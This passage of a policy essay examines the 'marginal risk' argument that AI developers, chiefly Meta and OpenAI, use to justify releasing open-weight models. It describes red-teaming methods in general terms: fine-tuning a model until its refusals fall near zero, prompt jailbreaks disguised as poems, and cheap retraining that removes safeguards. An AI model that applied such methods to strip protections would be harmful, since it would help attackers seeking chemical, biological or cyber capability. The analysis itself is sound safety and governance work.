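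The loop could raise the risk even if every company kept to its rules. In a hypothetical example, a well-guarded closed model gives attackers a 3.2% success rate. An open developer with a limit of 1 percentage point above the baseline publishes a model that gives them 4%. The closed developer then relaxes its safeguards until its model gives 3.9%, still below its rival's rate. The open developer measures its next model against 3.9% and publishes one that gives 4.8%, and the closed developer relaxes to 4.7%. Excluding a company's own models from its baseline would not stop this, because each company compares its model with the other's.

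These clauses are permissions, and Williams and colleagues describe no case in which a company had used one. They also accept the basic thought behind them. If a dangerous model is freely available, another company may gain little safety from costly safeguards. Their objection is that this follows only under conditions that often fail. They name three for deliberate misuse:

- Attackers must know about the riskier model. Some might otherwise use a famous, better-guarded one.
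- They must be able to switch to it easily. Moving from a closed model to an open one can be hard, because the user has to find the computing power and run it.
- The two models together must be no more useful than one. An attacker might use a strong closed model for the parts of a plan that look innocent and an open model for the rest.

Other harms grow with the number of users, whatever rivals do. If one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and a second company copies its weak safeguards, more people receive dangerous advice. A company also has to judge correctly how capable its rival's model is and how weak its safeguards are. Williams and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had been unsure in 2025 whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and judging another company's model is harder.

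Critics illustrated the problem with asbestos. A worker has jobs at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can truthfully argue that its own negligence made no difference, because the other four would have been enough. Some courts would hold all of them liable anyway. In a comment on *marginal risk is bs*, a reader gave figures for a similar case. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superhuman system and a 10% chance of making it safe, and the first to succeed determines the outcome for everyone. Catastrophe is then about 89% likely with three developers and 86% likely with two. The third developer's marginal risk is less than 3 points because the other two already make catastrophe so likely.

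A company can answer that it did not cause the others' negligence and that its own restraint would save almost nobody. This is accurate for one mine, or for one developer who arrives last. Taken alone, neither company's argument is circular, because each relies on a real fact about the other. The arguments become circular when both companies reason this way, and neither can see this by checking only its own argument. The circularity also gives the least careful company the most influence over everyone's standards.

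### OpenAI's test of its own open model

OpenAI had reason to study both sides of this exchange, since it sells closed models and in August 2025 released two open ones, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that before the release, the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach the "High" level of danger in OpenAI's own rules, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

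The first question uses a fixed threshold. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. OpenAI set that level before it tested gpt-oss, and a rival's new release does not change it. The baseline for the second question can move with each such release. By asking both questions, OpenAI used something close to the pair of limits that the critics wanted.

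*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers attacked their own model to find the worst case. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars for computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version, equipped with a web browser, on biology problems and another on hacking exercises. For comparison they used three Chinese open models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level.

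On the hacking comparison tests, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 or failed alongside it. No model completed any simulated network attack without hints. In biology, the hostile version scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other tests. It was generally the strongest of the open models, and it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. Before the hostile training, however, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

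Two of the researchers' choices pushed the result in opposite directions. They did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, which probably makes gpt-oss look further ahead of them than it was. This error counts against release, so it strengthens their conclusion. But for biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as an upper bound on what an attacker could get by tricking the real one. This in effect assumes that a closed model's safeguards give no protection. The comparison therefore measures ability and leaves out the supervision that an open release removes, which is the main thing that the mutual citing of safeguards conceals.

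A small increase in risk is also weak evidence about the overall level of risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best models on the tacit-knowledge test, open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. It also puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model on this test, though that figure may be for a different version. Matching rival models offers little reassurance when all of them are that close to expert performance.

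OpenAI's researchers wrote that developers must consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could together push open models to High or Critical levels without any clear jump. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. Their warning is hard to dismiss as hostile, since they were defending the release of gpt-oss at the time. The model joined the "currently available open-weights models" in Microsoft's baseline on the day it came out.

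### Net risks and gross benefits

If a company counts only the risks that a release adds to what would have happened anyway, it should count the benefits the same way. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* asked policymakers to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, and the US government's 2024 review applied the same comparison to both. By this standard, Meta's submission was lopsided because it did this only for the risks.

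Meta listed benefits to small businesses, medical researchers and Wikipedia's translators, and wrote that open models let developers build things that "would otherwise be prohibitively costly". A few pages later it argued that similar weights would be widely available anyway. If so, most of those developers could have built the same things with someone else's weights at the same price. Meta took these alternatives into account when it assessed the risks of release but not when it counted the benefits.

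Counting all of a release's benefits but only its marginal harms can greatly inflate the ratio of benefit to harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new open model saves hospitals $90 million a year and lets fraudsters steal an extra $30 million a year, and that a rival would publish an equivalent model four months later. The release itself then accounts for four months of each, or $30 million of savings and $10 million of fraud. The ratio is 3 to 1, the same as without a rival. A company that counts four months of fraud but a full year of savings gets 9 to 1.

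Llama does offer some benefits that other open models don't already provide, such as an American supplier. Competition between suppliers may also lower prices, and researchers learn from comparing several models. A careful account would separate these from the benefits of open models in general. Williams and colleagues also noticed that Meta's framework lets it weigh benefits when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold, so counting benefits too generously may lead it to accept weaker safeguards. Competitors can then cite those safeguards to justify weakening their own.

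There is no circle in this. Meta held two premises that do not fit together, and used each where it helped.

### Who picks the comparison

The company that wants to release a model usually also chooses the baseline, runs the tests and decides how much added risk is too much. The choice of baseline can determine the result, and a company that makes that choice after seeing its test scores can nearly always find a baseline that lets the model pass.

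Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* applied this criticism to gpt-oss. The article said OpenAI's approach might seem sensible but relied on a moving target and the company's internal rules, without external oversight. SecureBio did work with OpenAI on some of the biology tests, and METR gave feedback on the study, but neither could have stopped the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reviewed practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should publish advanced models.

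Meta's record gives the suspicion some support, since its baseline changed repeatedly and nobody outside the company could predict the next one. But not all the changes look like attempts to find the easiest test, because the July 2024 trials used the internet alone, the hardest baseline to pass. Also, of the developers assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only Meta had committed to looking for new risks after release and adding them to its risk models.

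Developers can also defend testing their own models by saying that they know them best and that the US government has lacked the capacity to test them. But neither reason explains why they wait for the results before setting the baseline and the limit. A company could easily publish both beforehand, and outsiders could then check its decision even if the company ran every test itself.

An argument is self-serving, and sometimes unreliable, when a developer chooses its own baseline, but that doesn't make it circular. A biased tester can still reach the right answer, and OpenAI published enough detail for others to judge whether it had. Transformer noted that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting any comparable evaluation. Those models also became part of everyone's baseline.

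## 2026: a closed model, new rules and a return to open weights

### Muse Spark stays closed

Zuckerberg had warned in July 2025 that Meta would be careful about what it published, and the company kept its next large model, Muse Spark, closed. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the model was available from 8 April in the Meta AI app and on its website, and selected users had access to a private API preview. Fortune (2026) noted that anyone could download Meta's earlier models, while this one was "at least for the moment, primarily an in-house tool".

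Meta gave no reason in the announcement for keeping the weights closed. In October, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in an interview that the company usually does not open its strongest models, for reasons of both safety and capability, as 凤凰网's *Meta发布“美国最强”开放权重模型* (2026) reported. The capability reason could mean that a strong model is too valuable to give away or that it is too large for most people to run. Zuckerberg had suggested both in 2025.

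Meta's rating of the model under its own safety rules is better evidence of its motives, and this time Meta published the rating.

### The rating before and after safeguards

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, assessed the model in three areas, first without safeguards and then with them. Meta rated the risk moderate or lower for cyberattacks and for loss of control (AI systems that people can no longer direct or shut down). It rated the risk high for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to an attack, and moderate or lower once safeguards were in place.

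The high rating fits the safety explanation but does not prove that safety was the reason, because a company with purely commercial motives would also have kept the model closed.

Part of the evidence came from 44 tasks that Meta developed with the British AI company Faculty and outside specialists. Each task represents a point at which people attempting an attack would otherwise get stuck. Meta counted a model's answers to a task as at least possibly enabling if they earned half of the available points on average. It gave the same tasks to three open-weight models, which it did not name. The table shows how many tasks the two stronger ones and Muse Spark passed:

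| Kind of task | Muse Spark | Strongest open model | Second open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical agents (15 tasks) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Biological agents (16 tasks) | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Planning, secrecy and other operations (13 tasks) | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| All 44 tasks | 30 | 29 | 12 |

A one-task difference is not meaningful in a test this small. The scores are also rough, because the strongest open model graded every answer, including its own, and specialists disagreed about how to mark some tasks. Meta ran the models without internet access or other tools, so all of them might do better in practice.

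Even so, this is close to the comparison that Meta's critics had wanted since 2023, and it favoured Meta. By the reasoning Meta gave the US government in 2024, a model that performs no better than one already available for download adds hardly any risk. Meta still rated Muse Spark's risk as high. It used the open models to check that its tests could tell strong models from weak ones, not to justify a lower rating.

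Other results show how much the choice of baseline would have mattered. On a test of practical virology, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, about level with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 (49.5%). It was 8 points ahead of the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 (41.6%) and almost 24 points ahead of Llama 4 Maverick (26.1%), from Meta's last open release.

The safeguards that lowered the rating included refusals, detection of people who keep trying to misuse the model, and long-term monitoring of accounts. Meta AI, the product built on Muse Spark, refused 98% of a set of questions on dangerous biology. Two Chinese open models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, refused 21% and 13%. When testers used five standard ways to get around refusals, Meta AI still refused more than 90% of the time.

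Meta assumed throughout that users did not have the weights, so it left out malicious fine-tuning. The lower rating therefore applies to Muse Spark on Meta's servers, where Meta can monitor accounts and filter answers, but not to a downloadable version of the same model.

The models' abilities were also growing quickly. In April, Muse Spark failed all ten of the most realistic network attacks in Meta's tests. On 9 July, Meta (2026) reported that, before safeguards, it could no longer rule out a high rating for Muse Spark 1.1 in cybersecurity as well as in chemistry and biology.

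### What the new rules tightened and loosened

Meta based these ratings on the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which replaced the 2025 framework on the day Muse Spark came out. Meta listed the main changes in a log at the end of the document. Some make the rules stricter and others relax them:

| Subject | 2025 rules | April 2026 rules | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of danger | Could the model "uniquely enable" a threat scenario? | Could it "substantially contribute to" one? | Tighter |
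| Measure for high risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations | Little change |
| Measure for critical risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations | Looser |
| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced models | Those that may exceed Meta's own models in a dangerous area, match one it has found dangerous, or took a very large amount of computing to train | Tighter |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, and loss of control | Tighter |

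The first change matters most for marginal risk. Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome and a substantially contributing one as "a material factor". A model that only matches a rival's can therefore be a material factor without being an essential one. Similarly, in the critics' asbestos example, some courts would hold every mine liable even though no mine made the difference alone.

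The new rules do not define "material" numerically, a weakness they share with the 2025 rules, which left "significant uplift" just as vague. Meta now gives figures for only some of its tests. In cybersecurity, testing starts with simple exercises in which a model must break into a single, lightly defended target. If the model succeeds within ten tries at least 75% of the time in any category, Meta has to run harder tests, and it treats the model as high risk until those are finished. The threshold is sensitive, because a model that solves an exercise on only 13% of independent tries will solve it at least once in ten tries about 75% of the time.

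Replacing "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" changed little. Meta's 2025 rules already allowed it to release a high-risk model once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, and the new rules set the same condition.

Meta loosened its rules for critical-risk models. It had promised to stop developing them, but may now continue if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. However, it also widened the critical category to include models that could contribute to a disaster while still in development, for instance if somebody stole the weights.

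Under the new definition of frontier AI, Meta can no longer publish a model as capable as the best in the world without applying its rules, as the old definition allowed. Muse Spark ranked fourth on a general index in April, so Meta might not have had to test it under the old definition. Meta tested it under the new one because it was likely to exceed the company's existing models. The computing threshold is 10^26 operations, roughly two and a half times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

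Meta did not remove every relative comparison:

- A closed or open release can still be critical because it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, so the old test survives in that row of the table of thresholds.
- The control group in an uplift study may still use existing AI models, and Meta did not exclude its own.
- In the cyber scenarios, Meta compares the cost of an attack with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". That looks like a fixed baseline from before AI. But Meta defines frontier AI as models that it is developing itself, and on that reading a rival's chatbot still belongs to the baseline.

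The rating of Muse Spark is the best guide to how Meta interpreted its own rules in April. In that rating, Meta did not discount capabilities that open models already had. This made little difference to the company because it could lower the rating with safeguards on its own servers. A high rating would be a much bigger problem for a model whose weights Meta wanted to publish.

### Published weights under the new rules

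Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) promised the same standards for open models, closed models and those behind an API. However, while Meta considers people who try to trick a closed model with prompts, for published weights it also considers people who can change the model's behaviour by training it further.

Meta added a second requirement for open models, that it must train the model on dangerous subjects before release to estimate the most that others could get out of it. OpenAI had done this with gpt-oss in 2025. Meta had not done it in its 2024 trials with Llama 3.1 405B or its tests of Muse Spark in April.

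Trained refusals seem unlikely to lower an open model's rating on these terms. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous questions as published, but only 3% after somebody retrains it for a few hundred dollars. The first figure is relevant to users of Meta's app, but the second applies to the attacker Meta describes in its rules on open weights, so the risk after safeguards is practically the same as before them.

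A model could meet one of Meta's numerical criteria and still have this problem. Meta's example of an acceptable result in biology was a model that refused or answered safely at least 80% of the time on the set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% under typical attacks. Meta used five kinds of attack on Muse Spark, all of them prompts, including questions disguised as poems or encyclopaedia entries. A model could resist all five and still lose its refusals after a few hours of fine-tuning, as Harris's team reported of Llama 2.

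Meta also wrote that safeguards should withstand attacks that are "realistic" for the kind of release and the threat scenario. Even if a small group with little skill would not retrain a model, as Meta might argue, it can download a copy that somebody else has altered. An uncensored version of Llama 2 appeared within two days of the model's release.

An open model could still earn a moderate rating in other ways. It might perform poorly on dangerous tasks even after Meta trained it on them. Meta might have kept the necessary knowledge out of the training data, although an attacker could put some of it back. Meta may also take account of barriers outside the model, such as the cost of computing or access to laboratories and restricted materials. Counting these barriers resembles the six-step method's condition about existing defences, and it is reasonable as long as Meta does not count the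 same barrier again whenever it publishes a stronger model.

Meta listed data filtering among Muse Spark's protections in April, but filtering was not enough. The version with most of its safety training removed still passed 30 of the 44 tasks.

### Muse Glimmer and the balance of power

On 10 August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. Fortune (2026) wrote that Meta's commitment to open weights had become less clear over the previous year, as the company mixed open releases with proprietary ones. Meta rated Glimmer's chemical and biological risk moderate or lower in the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, and under the new rules a model with that rating needs no special safeguards against catastrophe. Glimmer also scored far below the closed Muse Spark 1.2 on general tests.

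Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, Muse Spark. That detail appears in a copy of Glimmer's model card published by the Hugging Face user arpecious, who uploaded a version of the model as *Optime 30B*. Glimmer's licence allows this.

Zuckerberg published his essay *The Future is for Everyone* on the same day. Meta presents it as a philosophy, and its argument no longer relies mainly on marginal risk. Zuckerberg argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win unfairly in court, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, he argued that one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everybody had those skills, all systems would be safer. He concluded that safety depends on a balance of power, which requires distributing superintelligence widely.

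Zuckerberg's essay changes the baseline again. In 2023 he had compared Llama with the web, but in the essay he compared wide distribution with a future in which a few companies, governments or AI systems hold all the power. Almost any release looks good compared with that future.

The more likely alternative to publishing a model's weights is to offer the model through an app or an API. Meta does this for billions of people, and its plan for superintelligence relies mainly on free and cheap services. The lawyer and hacker examples support wide access, which a closed model can also provide.

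The best reason to want weights as well is that they limit the provider's power. Zuckerberg complained that one leading model had refused to help with a school's letter to prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. A user with the weights could remove that refusal through further training, but could remove a refusal to help with weapons in the same way.

Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous scenario for balance would be leading laboratories training powerful models and keeping them for themselves, so that outsiders had no models to check the laboratories' own. Selling access to a closed model would meet this objection, so the essay does not commit Meta to publishing its best weights. He promised only to "resume releasing some open source models".

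He also made two claims that affect how long a release adds risk. The first, that competitors copy innovations within months, is the familiar forecast that others will soon publish something similar. The second was that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". Both may be true, but if two months matter that much in competition between companies and countries, getting a model two months early also matters to an attacker. He also opposed restricting access to foreign open models, so under his approach the strong Chinese models that make Meta's own releases look less risky would remain available.

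Critics objected mainly to the premise. Platformer wrote that Zuckerberg was redefining AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the more pressing question was whether people could control the systems at all. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to help bring about a pause. Platformer's criticism is awkward for Meta, whose April rules had just added loss of control as a catastrophic risk. Zuckerberg did address control, arguing that many agents serving different people would hold one another in check. He offered no test of that claim, and it is not very reassuring if the agents share a fault because they come from the same few models.

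Under the April rules, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk could approve a release. Zuckerberg later said that no one person, including himself, should be the sole decision-maker. Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) also reported. This would separate the people who set the criteria from those who want to release the model, but only partly, because Zuckerberg controls the company and so has great influence over who sits on its board.

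### Muse Spark Open

Axios had also reported Meta's promise to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta released it nine weeks later, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open. This was a much harder case than Glimmer because Meta had rated the first Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and could not rule out that rating in two areas for version 1.1.

In its announcement, Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because open weights raise their own considerations. It also said it had tested the model under its rules, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta published the detailed results in a model card and promised a full evaluation report soon.

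If the renamed framework kept April's rules on open weights, Meta could have reached that result in several ways:

- Training the model on dangerous subjects showed that it was less capable than Meta had feared. The earlier high ratings were cautious, since they meant that Meta could not rule a danger out.
- The extra safety training removed dangerous abilities, or made refusals that are expensive to undo.
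- Meta judged that other barriers, such as access to materials, would still stop an attacker.
- Meta counted refusals that cheap fine-tuning can remove, which would contradict its own description of the attacker.

The announcement mentions only the extra training and "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". Those words describe how the model behaves as published, but on April's terms the more important result is how it behaves after hostile retraining. In the same announcement, Meta told developers they could tune the model further with a free tool, so they had a way to retrain it from the first day.

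Two Apple desktops lack the computing power to retrain a model of this size, but they can run a copy that somebody else has retrained.

The April rules required a timely report around each release, and gave a change from closed to open release as an example of when to update it promptly. Whether the report comes before the release also matters, because Meta can correct a closed model after a late report but not an open one.

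Meta did compare the model with Chinese open models, but on ordinary tasks. According to 凤凰网, Meta's own table put it ahead of the listed competitors on two tests, including one of software tool use, and behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on terminal programming, long software projects and a test of professional work. MiMo-V2.6-Pro and GLM-5.3 led an independent ranking cited by 智东西, which also placed Kimi K3, Step 5 Preview and Ling-3.1-flash ahead of Muse Spark Open, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash level with it. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) presented the launch as a challenge to Chinese developers.

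This gave Meta its strongest marginal-risk case yet. Several more capable open models were already available, and two earlier Chinese models had refused few dangerous questions in Meta's April tests. An attacker who wanted a capable model without supervision had little reason to wait for Meta's. But Meta did not make this argument in the safety section of its announcement, and relied on its own thresholds instead.

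The case would still have been incomplete because it relied on general scores. Meta could have given Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 the same hostile training, then repeated its 44 tasks with all three. That would have measured what the release added in one of the areas where Meta had found a high risk.

Meta kept its stronger models closed. Its developer site had listed Muse Spark 1.3 before Meta released the weights of the version based on 1.2, and The Straits Times noted that the open release followed two new closed models, Muse Wonder and Wonder Full. This practice matches Wang's remark about not opening the strongest models.

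### What is left of the marginal-risk argument

Meta no longer compares its model with web search. It can hardly claim that a model adds nothing to a search engine if it cannot rule out that the model would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological attack. Meta did not formally withdraw its claim about Llama, which may well have been right for the weaker models of 2023 and 2024.

Meta still compares its models with existing ones, but the comparison was its main reason for calling a release acceptable in 2024, whereas in 2026 Meta used it to choose and interpret tests. It rated the 2026 model by what the model could do. Meta also still forecasts that others will publish similar weights, now mostly as a reason for America to compete. Wang said that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that these should be American. That argument is about influence and has no bearing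 on whether a criminal gets more help.

Meta has answered some of the critics' charges of circularity more fully than others, and has gone furthest on the complaint about a rising baseline. If a model's danger depends on whether it is a material factor, the model does not become safer when a rival publishes an equally dangerous one. The new definition of frontier AI also helps, because a model that only matches one Meta has already found dangerous still has to go through the tests.

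Meta has also not joined the developers who cite one another's weak safeguards. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, it has no clause in its April rules allowing it to relax its protections if a rival's are weaker. It does assess other companies' models as a reference, so the temptation to relax its protections remains.

Meta has not answered the criticism that it counts its own earlier releases in the baseline. The April rules would not stop Meta from giving the control group in its next uplift study a copy of Muse Spark Open, which would matter if Meta took the lead among open models again.
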